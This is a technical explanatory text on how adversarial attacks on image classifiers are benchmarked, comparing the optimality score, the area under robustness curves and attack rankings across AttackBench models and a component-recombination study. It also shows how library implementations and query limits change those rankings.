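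Croce and Hein then combined the results from six networks, three for CIFAR-10 and three for handwritten digits, at five budgets each. For each attack they gave the mean robust accuracy over the 30 combinations, the number of times it did best, and its average and largest gap to the best attack. Removing one of the digit networks reversed the order of PGD and Carlini-Wagner. PGD was marginally ahead with all six networks, with a mean robust accuracy of 44.9% against 45.1%, but Carlini-Wagner was ahead without that network, with 40.9% against 43.0%.

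A mean distance over successes doesn't show how often an attack fails. On the same digit network, Carlini-Wagner's mean was 1.76 and FAB's was 1.12, but at a budget of 3 the network still classified 46.8% of the images correctly under Carlini-Wagner and none under FAB. A mean of 1.76 is compatible with that figure only if Carlini-Wagner found no adversarial example at any distance for most of those images, and the mean left them out.

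*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* reports the success rate, the mean distance over successes and the median distance. For the median, it counts each failure as the distance from the image to a uniform grey one, which is large but finite. The table shows results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on an undefended network. One version of Carlini-Wagner runs 100 iterations with a single value of the weight c, and the other runs 25 iterations with each of four values.

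| Attack | Success rate | Mean distance | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, one weight | 99.8% | 0.173 | 0.162 |
| DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.180 | 0.150 |
| Carlini-Wagner, four weights | 100% | 0.192 | 0.154 |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 100% | 0.150 | 0.133 |

DDN has the best mean and the best median. Among the other three attacks, the one-weight version of Carlini-Wagner has the best mean and the worst median. Its mean leaves out the two images on which it failed. Counting each as a distance of 10 would raise the mean to about 0.192, matching the four-weight version, which never failed.

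When it compares defences, the paper also reports robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5. On a network trained with DDN, robust accuracy was 67.9% under Carlini-Wagner, 68.0% under DDN and 69.9% under DeepFool. DeepFool was within two points of the other attacks on this measure, but its mean distance was much larger, at 1.53 against 0.89 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.87 for DDN. Most of the extra distance came from images on which no attack succeeded within 0.5.

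Pintor and colleagues scored FMN by its median distance after 1,000 queries. They counted failed attacks as infinite distances and images that the network already misclassified as zero. The zeros make the median depend on the network's accuracy on unmodified images. If a network misclassifies 10 of 100 images, the median is about the 40th smallest distance among the other 90, slightly lower than the median for correctly classified images alone.

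They also reported each median twice. In one version, they ran every attack 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the best result for each image. In the other, they used the same settings for all images. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, FMN had a smaller median than DDN in the first version (0.61 against 0.64) but a larger one in the second (0.67 against 0.66). FAB's median rose from 0.66 in the first version to 0.77 in the second. So the order can depend on how much tuning each image receives, even with one metric and one network.

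### The area under the robustness curve

The robustness curve avoids the choice of a budget by including all of them. Write ρ_a(ε) for the robust accuracy at budget ε under attack a. At ε = 0 this is the model's clean accuracy, its accuracy on unaltered images. The area under the curve reduces it to one number:

area_a = ∫ ρ_a(ε) dε, from 0 to an end point ε₀.

A smaller area means a stronger attack. In the five-image example, A's curve stays at 100% up to a budget of 0.10, then drops to 20%, where it stays up to 2.0. With an end point of 0.60, the area is 0.10 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.20. B's curve stays at 100% up to 0.15, then drops to 20%, where it stays up to 0.60, so its area is 0.15 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.24.

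The area has a simpler interpretation. Each image counts towards robust accuracy at every budget below its distance, and at no budget above it. It therefore adds a strip of height 1/n to the area, and the length of the strip is d_i, or ε₀ if d_i is larger. Adding up the strips gives

area_a = (1/n) × sum of min(d_i, ε₀).

The area is thus the mean distance after every distance above ε₀ is replaced by ε₀. For A this gives (4 × 0.10 + 0.60)/5 = 0.20, the same as before. If ε₀ were infinite, the area would be the ordinary mean. The end point ε₀ therefore limits how much a very large distance or a failure can count.

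### The optimality score

Cinà and colleagues take the end point from the attack frontier, the curve built from each image's smallest distance over the pool (its frontier distance, d*_i). The end point ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the frontier's robust accuracy reaches zero, which is the same as the largest d*_i. The optimality score of attack a on one model is then

score_a = (ρ(0) × ε₀ − area_a) / (ρ(0) × ε₀ − area*),

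where ρ(0) is the clean accuracy and area* is the area under the frontier. The product ρ(0) × ε₀ is the area for an attack that finds nothing up to ε₀, so such an attack scores 0, while an attack that matches the frontier scores 100%. (The formula as printed in AttackBench has ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ(0). Taken literally, this would be zero, because the frontier ends at ε₀. The accompanying text describes the clean accuracy, and Scionis and colleagues print the formula with ρ(0).)

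In the example, the frontier consists of the four distances of 0.10 from A and the one of 0.60 from B, so ε₀ is 0.60 and the frontier's area is 0.20.

| | Area up to 0.60 | Optimality score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.20 | (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.60 − 0.20) = 100% |
| Attack B | 0.24 | (0.60 − 0.24)/(0.60 − 0.20) = 90% |
| Frontier | 0.20 | 100% |

A gets a perfect score although its perturbation on the fifth image is more than three times as large as B's. The cut-off mean explains why. Substituting it into the formula gives

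score_a = sum of (ε₀ − min(d_i, ε₀)) / sum of (ε₀ − d*_i),

with both sums over the correctly classified images only, since misclassified ones cancel out. The most that an image can add to the upper sum is ε₀ − d*_i, so this difference is the image's weight in the score. Each of the first four images has a weight of 0.50. The fifth has a weight of zero, because its frontier distance is itself the end point.

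The score is therefore a weighted average that gives the easiest images the most weight and the hardest image none. Under Cinà and colleagues' formula, A would still score 100% if it had found nothing on the fifth image. This contradicts their statement that an attack has a perfect average over models only when it finds the smallest perturbation for every image on every model.

Images almost as hard as the hardest one have weights close to zero, so doing badly on a group of hard images also barely lowers an attack's score. Even failing completely on an image of ordinary difficulty lowers the score by only about 1/n. For example, in Cinà and colleagues' results for an undefended network, an implementation of APGD-t that succeeded on 99.6% of the images scored 98.7%, while a DDN implementation that succeeded on all of them scored 98.0%.

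### How one hard image changes the scale

The hardest image has zero weight, but it sets ε₀, which affects the weights of all the others. Suppose the test set has a sixth image on which A and B find the same distance. The table shows their scores for two possible values of that distance, and also includes a variant of A that finds no adversarial example on the fifth image.

| Test set | ε₀ | Attack A | Attack B | A, failing on image 5 |
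|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five images | 0.60 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Sixth image at distance 2 | 2 | 84.4% | 97.8% | 84.4% |
| Sixth image at distance 10 | 10 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 80.8% |

B's score rises from 90% to 99.6%, although its perturbations on the first four images are still 50% larger than A's. The reason is clearest in the shortfall from a perfect score, which is

100% − score_a = average excess over the frontier / (ε₀ − average frontier distance),

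with both averages over the correctly classified images and distances again cut off at ε₀. A very hard image increases the denominator but leaves the excess on the other images almost unchanged, so the scores of all attacks that find something on every image move towards 100%. Because the end point is a maximum, one image in 10,000 is enough to have this effect.

Small differences between high scores can therefore mean sizeable differences in distance. Suppose the frontier ends at 4 and has an average distance of 0.8. Each percentage point of optimality lost then adds 0.032 to the average distance, which is 4% of the frontier's average, so an attack that scores 97% finds perturbations about 12% larger than the frontier's on average. The same score corresponds to a different excess on a model with a different end point.

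Adding the sixth image also reverses the order of A and B, even though they do equally well on it. With five images, the cut-off at 0.60 hides A's poor result on the fifth. With an end point of 2, that result counts in full. The last column shows that stretching the scale doesn't hide a complete failure in the same way, because the failed image's distance grows with the end point. As ε₀ increases, the score approaches the share of images, excluding the hardest one, for which the attack finds any adversarial example. Here that share is four out of five.

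Adding an attack can also change the order of the existing ones. In the six-image example with the sixth image at distance 2, B leads A by 97.8% to 84.4%. If a third attack finds a perturbation of 0.60 on the sixth image and fails on all the others, the frontier again ends at 0.60, A returns to 100% and B to 90%. Cinà and colleagues point out that adding an attack to their benchmark requires only recalculating scores from stored results, not rerunning the older attacks. Because this recalculation can reorder the older attacks, a score should always come with the pool of attacks, the query limit and the set of images used to compute it.

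These effects follow from the formula, but the small examples exaggerate them. In a test set of thousands of images with many hard ones, adding one more image usually moves the end point only slightly. How much the end point matters on a real model depends on how far its hardest images are from the rest. This gap is visible in the robustness curve but not in the score.

### Why use the score at all?

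The older summaries, success rates and medians, have worse problems when used to rank many attacks. Cinà and colleagues object that they don't allow a direct comparison between fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks, and don't show whether an attack keeps succeeding at larger budgets or how far a result is from the best possible one.

The optimality score deals with the first complaint because it needs only one distance per image, which a search over budgets can supply for a fixed-budget attack. PGD, which was absent from Croce and Hein's table of mean distances, can therefore be ranked with FAB. The score also covers every budget up to the end of the frontier, so PGD's weakness at budgets of 1 and above would lower its score. A comparison at 0.5 would not show that weakness.

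A failed attack has an infinite distance, which becomes ε₀, so failures need no special rule. This is much better than dropping failures and less arbitrary than using the distance to a grey image, although ε₀ still depends on the pool.

Comparing attacks with the frontier also makes it easier to combine models. FAB's mean distance was 0.21 on the undefended network and 0.70 on the one trained for l2 robustness. If another attack's perturbations were 10% larger than FAB's on both, its mean distance would exceed FAB's by 0.02 on the first and 0.07 on the second, so a plain average of distances over models would mostly reflect the robust ones. The score instead measures each shortfall on the model's own scale. This keeps a model from dominating just because its distances are largest, although the scale still depends on the hardest image, as shown above.

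The score is not enough for someone who needs the smallest perturbation on hard images. Cinà and colleagues also publish the success rate at an unlimited budget, which reveals complete failures but not the weaknesses of an attack like A, whose success rate is 100%. A high percentile of the distances, such as the 95th, would reveal those weaknesses if they affected more than 5% of the images. The individual distances also show which images an attack handles badly.

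### From one model to several

To rank attacks, Cinà and colleagues average the optimality scores over a set of M models:

average optimality = (score on model 1 + … + score on model M)/M.

The worst case over the same models is the lowest optimality:

lowest optimality = the smallest of the M scores.

Both numbers average over images, so even the lowest optimality does not measure how an attack performs on the hardest images for the model where it does worst.

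## Which attacks win on average and which on their worst model

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 42 implementations of l2 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models. DDN and APGD share the highest average optimality, at 92.9%. DDN also ranks first when attacks are compared by their lowest optimality on any model, at 83.2%. Both rankings depend heavily on two of the models, and leaving out either model changes the order.

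### How AttackBench runs an attack

AttackBench wraps each model in code that counts forward and backward passes. After 2,000 passes on an image, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but gets no further information. The wrapper also keeps the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, which helps attacks that return their last result instead of their best one.

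Every implementation ran on all 10,000 test images, with default settings for every attack except Carlini-Wagner. Most versions of Carlini-Wagner take 10,000 steps by default for each value of the weight c, so Cinà and colleagues shortened the search to fit the limit.

The five models have very different defences. The table names the four defended ones after the first authors of their defences.

| Model | Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images |
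|---|---|---|
| Undefended | None; the network is a WideResNet-28-10, a common design | 94.8% |
| Zhang | Certified training, which aims at predictions that a proof can show to be stable | 39.0% |
| Stutz | Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, meant to carry over to attacks not used in training | 89.9% |
| Xiao | k-winners-take-all, in which a layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero | 65.5% |
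| Wang | Adversarial training with extra images from a generative model | 92.4% |

The accuracies follow from the benchmark's results because the version of APGD in TorchAttacks, a library of attacks, stopped after a single forward pass and so succeeded only on images that the model already misclassified. The Zhang model classifies only about 3,900 of the 10,000 images correctly, and only those images affect its optimality scores. The average gives every model the same weight, so each of those images counts about 2.4 times as much as an image that the undefended model classifies correctly.

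The published scores also have a problem. The same implementation found no perturbation for any correctly classified image, so its optimality should be zero, but its published score on the undefended model is 66.2%. A version of PGD in the DeepRobust library succeeded on only 9.5% of images on the Wang model, yet its score is 67.6%. The scoring code may draw a straight line from the last point of an incomplete curve down to zero at the end point, although Cinà and colleagues describe no such step. Either way, the scores of implementations that often fail are unreliable. The seven attacks compared below succeeded on at least 95% of images on every model, so the problem should affect them much less.

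The preprint and the conference version both give a total of 815 experiments, but the parts they list add up to 650, with 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet. The l2 results on CIFAR-10 are complete, though, with a score for each of the 42 implementations on each of the five models.

### Seven attacks on five models

The table shows optimality scores in percent. The DDN implementation comes from the Foolbox library, APGD and APGD-t are the original implementations, and the other four attacks come from the AdvLib library.

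| Attack | Undefended | Zhang | Stutz | Xiao | Wang | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 | 83.2 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 81.1 |
| APGD-t | 98.9 | 78.6 | 92.0 | 93.9 | 97.5 | 92.2 | 78.6 |
| PDGD | 97.9 | 82.3 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 96.8 | 91.7 | 82.3 |
| FMN | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 | 81.2 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 | 37.6 |
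| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 | 1.2 |

The first five averages match those in the conference version, where Cinà and colleagues list these attacks as the top five. ALMA and FAB are not sixth and seventh in the full benchmark, which also includes the Foolbox version of the basic iterative method (PGD without a random start), with an average of 88.3%, and Carlini-Wagner, whose best version averages 81.8%. That version's lowest score is 58.2%, on the Zhang model.

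When the attacks are ranked by lowest score, DDN stays first, PDGD rises to second and FMN to third. APGD drops from a tie for first to fourth, and APGD-t from third to fifth. These five attacks are close on both measures, with averages within 2.1 points of each other and lowest scores within 4.6. PDGD's rank is the least certain because PDGD failed on 5% of all images on the Zhang model, or about one in eight of those the model classifies correctly, which is enough for the scoring problem to matter.

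Of the seven attacks, ALMA has the highest score on the Wang model and shares the highest on the undefended one, but it averages 76% because it does badly on the Stutz and Xiao models. FAB's average differs from ALMA's by only 0.6 points. It does well on four models but fails almost completely on the Xiao model, where its score is 36.4 points below ALMA's lowest.

FAB's success rate doesn't reflect this failure. It found an adversarial example for 98.2% of images on the Xiao model, but the perturbations were so large that they added almost nothing to its optimality score. DeepFool has a similar problem on all the models. The Foolbox version succeeded on 98.6% of images on average, but its average optimality was 40.6%.

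The seven attacks also differ more on some models than on others. The gap between the best and worst attack is 2.0 points on the undefended model, 2.8 on the Wang model, 10.1 on the Zhang model, 35.4 on the Stutz model and 92.7 on the Xiao model. Each model contributes a fifth of the average, so neither the undefended model nor the Wang model can shift two attacks relative to each other by much more than half a point. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the three less conventional defences, the Zhang, Stutz and Xiao models.

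### Why DDN and APGD tie

DDN and APGD have the same total score across the five models, 464.4 to one decimal place, but they perform very differently on two of them. APGD leads by 9.6 points on the Xiao model. DDN leads by 7.6 points on the Zhang model and by 0.1, 1.3 and 0.6 points on the other three, for a total of 9.6.

The other attacks also tend to rank in opposite orders on the Zhang and Xiao models. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the seven attacks, it is −0.75 between the Zhang and Xiao models, compared with 0.87 between the undefended and Wang models. An average over the Zhang and Xiao models can therefore make two attacks look equally good when each is much better than the other on one of the models.

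Because the two attacks tie, the choice for someone who can run only one depends on which model the new defence resembles. Running both helps more than running two attacks that are strong on the same models. Keeping the smaller perturbation for each image would score at least as high on each model as the better of the two attacks, so the average would be at least 94.8% and the lowest score at least 88.7%. This would take up to twice as many queries.

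The ImageNet results favour DDN slightly. On four models, one undefended and three adversarially trained, DDN again has the highest average, 98.6%, followed by APGD-t at 98.1%. APGD is fifth at 95.9%. But Cinà and colleagues ran only nine l2 implementations there, and none of the four models has a defence like Zhang's or Xiao's, the defences that separate DDN from APGD on CIFAR-10.

### Leaving out one model at a time

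Recomputing the average without each model in turn shows how much the ranking owes to the choice of models.

| Attack | All five | Without undefended | Without Zhang | Without Stutz | Without Xiao | Without Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 92.9 | 91.6 | 93.9 | 91.6 | 95.3 | 92.0 |
| APGD | 92.9 | 91.6 | 95.8 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 92.1 |
| APGD-t | 92.2 | 90.5 | 95.6 | 92.2 | 91.8 | 90.9 |
| PDGD | 91.7 | 90.2 | 94.1 | 90.3 | 93.7 | 90.5 |
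| FMN | 90.8 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 | 89.4 |
| ALMA | 76.0 | 70.3 | 74.4 | 79.4 | 85.7 | 70.5 |
| FAB | 75.4 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 70.0 | 94.0 | 70.4 |

Three different attacks can come first, depending on which model is left out. Without the Xiao model, FAB rises from last to second, and APGD drops to fifth. Without the Zhang model, APGD is first and DDN is only fourth. Without the Stutz model, APGD-t is first. Removing either the undefended model or the Wang model has almost no effect on the order.

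The lowest scores depend on even fewer models, because each of the seven attacks has its lowest score on either the Zhang or the Xiao model. Removing the Xiao model puts FAB second by lowest score too, at 86.1%. Removing the Zhang model puts APGD first at 92.8% and APGD-t second at 92.0%, while DDN drops to fourth at 83.2%. Ranking by lowest score is therefore no less sensitive to the set of models than ranking by average.

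### What can five models support?

Using the full test set makes the score on each model fairly precise, but five models is still a small sample. The average difference between DDN and APGD across them is 0.0 points. If the models were a random sample of defences, the standard error would be about 2.8 points, so either attack could have a real advantage of several points.

DDN scores higher than both FMN and FAB on all five models, so it ranks above them on average regardless of how the models are weighted. Its average is only 2.1 points above FMN's, with a standard error of about 0.8 on the difference.

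Most pairs have no such clear winner, and comparing two attacks by the number of models each wins on, instead of by average score, can reverse their order. APGD-t beats DDN on three of the five models but has a lower average, because it loses by a lot on the Zhang and Stutz models and wins by less than a point on two of the other three. It also beats APGD, PDGD, FMN and FAB on three models each. Against ALMA, it wins on two models, loses on two and ties on the undefended model. APGD-t is the only one of the seven attacks that wins on at least as many models as it loses on against every other attack, but it ranks third by average score and fifth by lowest score.

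Cinà and colleagues chose the models for variety rather than at random. This helps to expose attacks that work only on some defences, but it also means that the average doesn't estimate how an attack would do on the defences a tester usually meets. For a conventional adversarially trained model, the Wang column is more relevant than the average. ALMA leads there with 98.4% and the last of the seven attacks scores 95.6%, but one model is weak evidence for ranking attacks this close.

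The results support dividing the attacks into two groups. DDN, APGD, APGD-t, PDGD and FMN score at least 78.6% on every model, while ALMA and FAB each have at least one score below 40%. Within the first group, DDN is better than FMN on these models, but the benchmark doesn't establish a single best attack.

### Should the lowest score decide the ranking?

The argument for ranking attacks by their lowest score is that a researcher testing a new defence doesn't know in advance which attacks it will disrupt. If the chosen attack is weak on that defence, the researcher will overestimate the defence's robustness, however well the attack does on other models. This would happen to someone who used FAB on a defence that behaved like Xiao's, even though FAB scores more than 95% on three models.

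The average also depends on how many similar models the benchmark contains. If Cinà and colleagues added five models on which every attack scored the same as on the Wang model, FAB's average would rise from 75.4% to 85.5%, although FAB had not improved on any model. Its lowest score would stay at 1.2%.

Ranking attacks by their lowest score ignores their results on the other four models. A hypothetical attack that scored 84% on all five models would rank above DDN, whose lowest score is 83.2%. Yet few testers would prefer it, because DDN would find smaller perturbations on average on four of the five models and score more than 12 points higher on three of them.

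Taking the minimum also assumes that a score of 83% on the Xiao model is equivalent to 83% on the Zhang model, although each model's scale depends on its hardest image. The average has the same weakness, but a change in one model's scale can completely change the minimum.

The choice between average-case and worst-case rankings also depends partly on how much expert attention each test gets. If testers can recognise the Xiao model's type of defence and attack it by other means, FAB's failure on this very unusual model is weak evidence about its value elsewhere. If they apply attacks automatically, without examining the model, the failure matters a great deal.

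An attack's lowest score is more useful for ruling out attacks than for ranking the best ones. It is a good reason not to rely on ALMA or FAB alone, but FMN's lowest score of 81.2% is only a weak reason to prefer it to APGD, whose lowest is 81.1%. APGD is more than 11 points better than FMN on the Xiao model and about 4 points worse on the Zhang model.

### Building 576 attacks from parts

AttackBench compares attacks as originally designed, so two attacks usually differ in several ways at once. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) instead splits eight known attacks into components and recombines them.

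| Part of the attack | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner, DLR, or simply the logit of the true class |
| Weighting of the gradients of different classes | DeepFool's rule, the rule of an older attack that changes few pixels, or none |
| Norm used to scale the gradient | l0 (number of changed values), l2 or l∞ (largest single change) |
| Method of taking steps | Plain gradient descent, Adam, APGD's method or FAB's method |
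| Random starting point | Yes or no |
| Carlini-Wagner's tanh substitution | Yes or no |

There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 combinations, 192 for each norm. Eight correspond to the known attacks, and Sheatsley and colleagues count the other 568 as new. They ran each attack for 1,000 iterations in ten trials. They used seven datasets, including CIFAR-10, handwritten digits, clothing, phishing websites, malware and network traffic, and trained one model normally and another adversarially on each. DDN, FMN, ALMA and PDGD are not among the combinations, so the study can't confirm or refute their rankings in AttackBench.

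To rank the attacks, Sheatsley and colleagues defined the Pareto Ensemble Attack. At each budget, it takes the results of whichever single attack reduces the model's accuracy most. An attack ranks higher when the area between its robustness curve and the ensemble's is smaller.

This standard is weaker than AttackBench's attack frontier, which can choose a different attack for each image. Suppose attack P needs a perturbation of 0.2 on the first image and 1.0 on the second, while attack Q needs 1.0 on the first and 0.2 on the second. At a budget of 0.2, each attack leaves the model with 50% accuracy, so the Pareto Ensemble Attack does too, and its accuracy curve reaches zero only at 1.0. The attack frontier uses the smaller perturbation for each image, so its curve reaches zero at 0.2. The area under the curve is 0.6 for the Pareto Ensemble Attack and 0.2 for the attack frontier.

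Even by this weaker standard, no single attack was best at every budget. The study also counts computing time in the budget by scoring each attack as the size of its perturbation plus θ times the time it took, where a lower score is better. θ ranges from 0, the usual case, to 2. For l2 attacks on the handwritten digits, the ranking changes gradually as θ rises.

### New combinations and old attacks

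Before using the area, Sheatsley and colleagues also ranked the attacks on handwritten digits by the budget they needed to bring accuracy below 1%. Carlini-Wagner came 69th among the 192 combinations that use the l2 norm. It needed a budget of 0.24 on a normalised scale, twice the 0.12 that the best combination needed. They take results like this as evidence that the known attacks are not the best available.

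However, it is doubtful that the winning attacks are new. According to the appendix, the two best l2 combinations both use APGD's method of taking steps, the DLR loss and an l2 gradient, and differ only in whether they start from a random point. Both are very close to the l2 form of APGD that Croce and Hein had already tested. The study counts them as new because its list of known attacks includes APGD only for l∞. The study's version of Carlini-Wagner was also weaker than the original, because it fixed the weight c at 1 to avoid searching for it.

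DeepFool and FAB came only 136th and 137th in this comparison. Both reduced accuracy steeply at very small budgets but never got it below 1%, so the study counts the budget they needed as infinite. A ranking by the budget needed for near-total failure depends entirely on the last few images, so an attack that does extremely well on most images but misses a few ranks low. Sheatsley and colleagues call the measure crude for this reason and prefer the area, which gives little weight to those images.

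### Do rankings carry over to robust models?

When attacks on the handwritten digits were ranked by area, with no weight on time, the ten best l2 attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. An attack chosen at random would rank about 288 on average, so these ten typically did worse than a random choice. Sheatsley and colleagues found that adversarial training changed l2 rankings substantially, especially on the digits, the clothing images and the malware data. Giving time more weight generally made the l2 rankings more similar, probably because an attack that is slow on one model tends to be slow on the other.

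There is little reason to expect this result, including the figure of 445, to apply to CIFAR-10. In the same study, attack rankings on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to any other dataset, whichever norm the attack used. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that this is because CIFAR-10 inputs have several times as many dimensions as those of the next largest datasets.

In AttackBench, the rankings of the seven attacks on the undefended and adversarially trained Wang models agree closely, with a correlation of 0.87. The two findings are compatible because most of the 576 combinations are untuned mixtures, and a part that is harmless on one model may ruin the attack on another. The seven attacks in AttackBench had already done well in their original papers, often on both kinds of model. The two studies also differ in their adversarial training. For CIFAR-10, Sheatsley and colleagues list three epochs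 of PGD with a step size of 0.01. This could mean three attack steps per image or three passes through the training data, but either would be a light form of adversarial training.

### Which parts help?

Sheatsley and colleagues then made 1,690 comparisons between two options for the same part of an attack, such as two losses, each under one condition, such as a particular dataset. They measured how often attacks with one option had a smaller area than otherwise matching attacks with the other. This frequency differed by 10 percentage points or more between ordinary and adversarially trained models in only 334 comparisons. Most parts were therefore about as useful on both kinds of model, even though the ranking of whole attacks could change drastically.

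The largest change was in the loss on CIFAR-10, where cross-entropy beat DLR in about 51% of pairs on the ordinary model and in 96% on the adversarially trained one. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that this is partly because adversarial training used cross-entropy. They pooled attacks for all three norms in this comparison, so the result is not specific to l2.

In AttackBench, the two best attacks on the adversarially trained Wang model, ALMA and APGD-t, both use a form of DLR. This seems to contradict Sheatsley and colleagues' result, but the two attacks differ from the others in much more than the loss. APGD allows a closer comparison, since the original code uses cross-entropy and AdvLib's version uses DLR by default. They score 96.0% and 95.7% on the Wang model, a very small difference in the same direction as Sheatsley and colleagues' result. Their figure of 96% of pairsměasures how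 consistently one loss wins, but not the size of the difference.

The studies also differ on Adam. Sheatsley and colleagues found it the best method of taking steps in half of the 503 significant comparisons that involved it, ahead of plain gradient descent at 33% and APGD's method at 16%. Cinà and colleagues found that the leading attacks across all norms used Adam or momentum only occasionally. Nearly all of those attacks scaled the gradient independently of its original length, and none of the top-ranked ones used a fixed step size. The recombination study is better for isolating the effect of a single part because it holds the others constant. For choosing a finished attack for CIFAR-10, AttackBench is more useful, because it tests attacks with the settings their authors or library maintainers chose, and its scores include the effect of those settings.

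## How code and query limits change the ranking

Those settings and the code that implements an attack can matter more than the choice of algorithm. On the Wang model, the seven attacks compared above score within 2.8 points of one another, while two versions of FMN differ by 48 points. The table shows the strongest and weakest versions of four attacks in the results of Cinà and colleagues. BIM is the basic iterative method, and ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The pass counts are averages over all test images.

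| Model | Attack | Version | Forward + backward passes | Success rate | Optimality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | APGD | Original | 935 + 915 | 100% | 96.0% |
| Wang | APGD | ART | 945 + 411 | 99.3% | 54.3% |
| Wang | FMN | Original | 1,000 + 1,000 | 100% | 96.4% |
| Wang | FMN | Foolbox | 809 + 809 | 100% | 48.0% |
| Wang | PGD | TorchAttacks | 1,000 + 990 | 100% | 94.9% |
| Wang | PGD | AdvLib | 999 + 989 | 100% | 29.4% |
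| Undefended | BIM | Foolbox | 1,000 + 990 | 100% | 97.4% |
| Undefended | BIM | ART | 813 + 788 | 93.0% | 34.2% |

Most of these gaps do not appear in the success rates, because the weak versions still find adversarial examples, but with much larger perturbations. The gaps are large enough to change the ranking. ART's version of APGD averages 71.5% over the five models, and if the benchmark had tested only that version, APGD would rank below ALMA and FAB instead of sharing first place with DDN.

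No library implements every attack well. AdvLib supplies four of the seven attacks compared above, yet its PGD is the weakest of the five versions on the Wang model. On the undefended model, ART's PGD scores 96.1%, but its BIM, which is nearly the same algorithm, scores 34.2%. Cinà and colleagues warn that faulty implementations may have inflated results in published papers.

### Counting to 2,000

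The wrapper around each model counts forward and backward passes with hooks, functions that run automatically on each pass. It keeps a separate count for each image because an attack processes 128 CIFAR-10 images at a time and some reach the limit before others. It also identifies each image by a hash, a code computed from the pixel values, so that results stay with the right image if the order changes.

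Forward and backward passes count equally toward the query limit. That seems fair on the Wang model, where AdvLib's FAB took 288 seconds for 360 forward and 1,619 backward passes, and its DDN took 280 seconds for 999 of each. Running time can still differ a lot at similar pass counts. On the same model, the original APGD took 709 seconds and AdvLib's version took 277. A search over perturbation budgets soon needs a different budget for each image, and only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget attack process images with different budgets in one batch.

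Under the limit, DDN can take 1,000 steps, but APGD can take only about 100 for each of the ten budgets it searches over. The published counts are consistent with this. On the undefended model, which classifies 94.8% of the images correctly before the attack, the original APGD averaged 1,896 passes per image. That is 2,000 passes per correctly classified image, if the attack uses almost none on the rest.

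### Where the gaps come from

ART's APGD starts from five random points by default, while the original and AdvLib versions use one. If each start takes 100 steps, testing one perturbation budget takes 5 × 200 = 1,000 passes, and the search ends after two budgets instead of ten. For an image 0.3 from the boundary, the attack succeeds at budgets of 1 and 0.5, then runs out of passes. It reports a distance of about 0.5, while the full search would have reached 0.301.

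Cinà and colleagues give this explanation for APGD's l1 results (the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes). It probably explains only part of the l2 results. ART's version averaged 1,356 passes per image on the Wang model, or about 1,470 per correctly classified image, so the limit can't have stopped it on all of them. On the undefended model, ART's version scores 95.8%, only 2.1 points below the original, possibly because a successful start makes the others unnecessary. Restarts would then add many passes mainly on models where single runs often fail.

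Without a query limit, five restarts can only help, and a library maintainer who expects users to test one budget at a time might reasonably choose them.

An attack that needs the gradient of the difference between two logits can subtract the logits first and make one backward pass. The original FAB and ART's Carlini-Wagner compute the two gradients separately and then subtract, which gives the same result but takes two passes. The loss seems small for FAB, whose original version scores 93.6% on the Wang model, against 95.6% for AdvLib's. ART's Carlini-Wagner scores 68.8% on that model, against 94.4% for Foolbox's. But it also succeeded on only 61.2% of images, so its upper bound on the weight c may contribute as much to the low score as the extra passes.

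On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues report an average l2 score of 36.2% for the original APGD, which uses cross-entropy loss by default, and 95.9% for AdvLib's version, which uses DLR. They point to the loss as a difference between the two versions. The gap is weaker evidence for an effect of the loss than it appears, because they did not run either version with the other's loss. Their table of top attacks also contradicts the 36.2%, since it lists the two versions together as giving the same or very similar l2 results on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the averages are 92.9% for the original and 90.8% for AdvLib's.

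**Rounding.** AdvLib has two versions of DDN, plain DDN and DDN-NQ. On the Stutz model, DDN-NQ scores 98.0% and plain DDN 82.4%, while on the Wang model they are 0.3 points apart. "NQ" probably stands for "no quantisation", meaning that this version does not round colour values to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. This would explain the pattern, because rounding erases a perturbation of size 0.1 spread evenly over the image, which changes each value by less than half a level, but hardly affects the larger perturbations needed to fool a robust model.

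The wrapper corrects for attacks that return the last perturbation they tried instead of the best one they found, so this fault explains none of the gaps in the table. But someone who calls the same library directly may get worse results than the benchmark reports. In the DDN example above, a run that ended at step 6 would return a correctly classified image, even though step 5 produced a misclassified one at radius 0.945.

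Cinà and colleagues do not explain the low scores of Foolbox's FMN, ART's BIM or AdvLib's PGD. When the attacks limit the largest single change instead of the l2 norm, Foolbox's FMN has exactly the same score as the original FMN on the Zhang, Stutz and Xiao models. Its low l2 score is therefore probably due to the l2-specific part of the code, or to a default that suits only the other norm.

### Whom does a shared limit favour?

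A limit of 2,000 passes favours DDN, FMN, PDGD and ALMA, which need one run and two passes per step. It disadvantages FAB, which uses many backward passes, and any attack that repeats its search for different budgets, weights or starting points.

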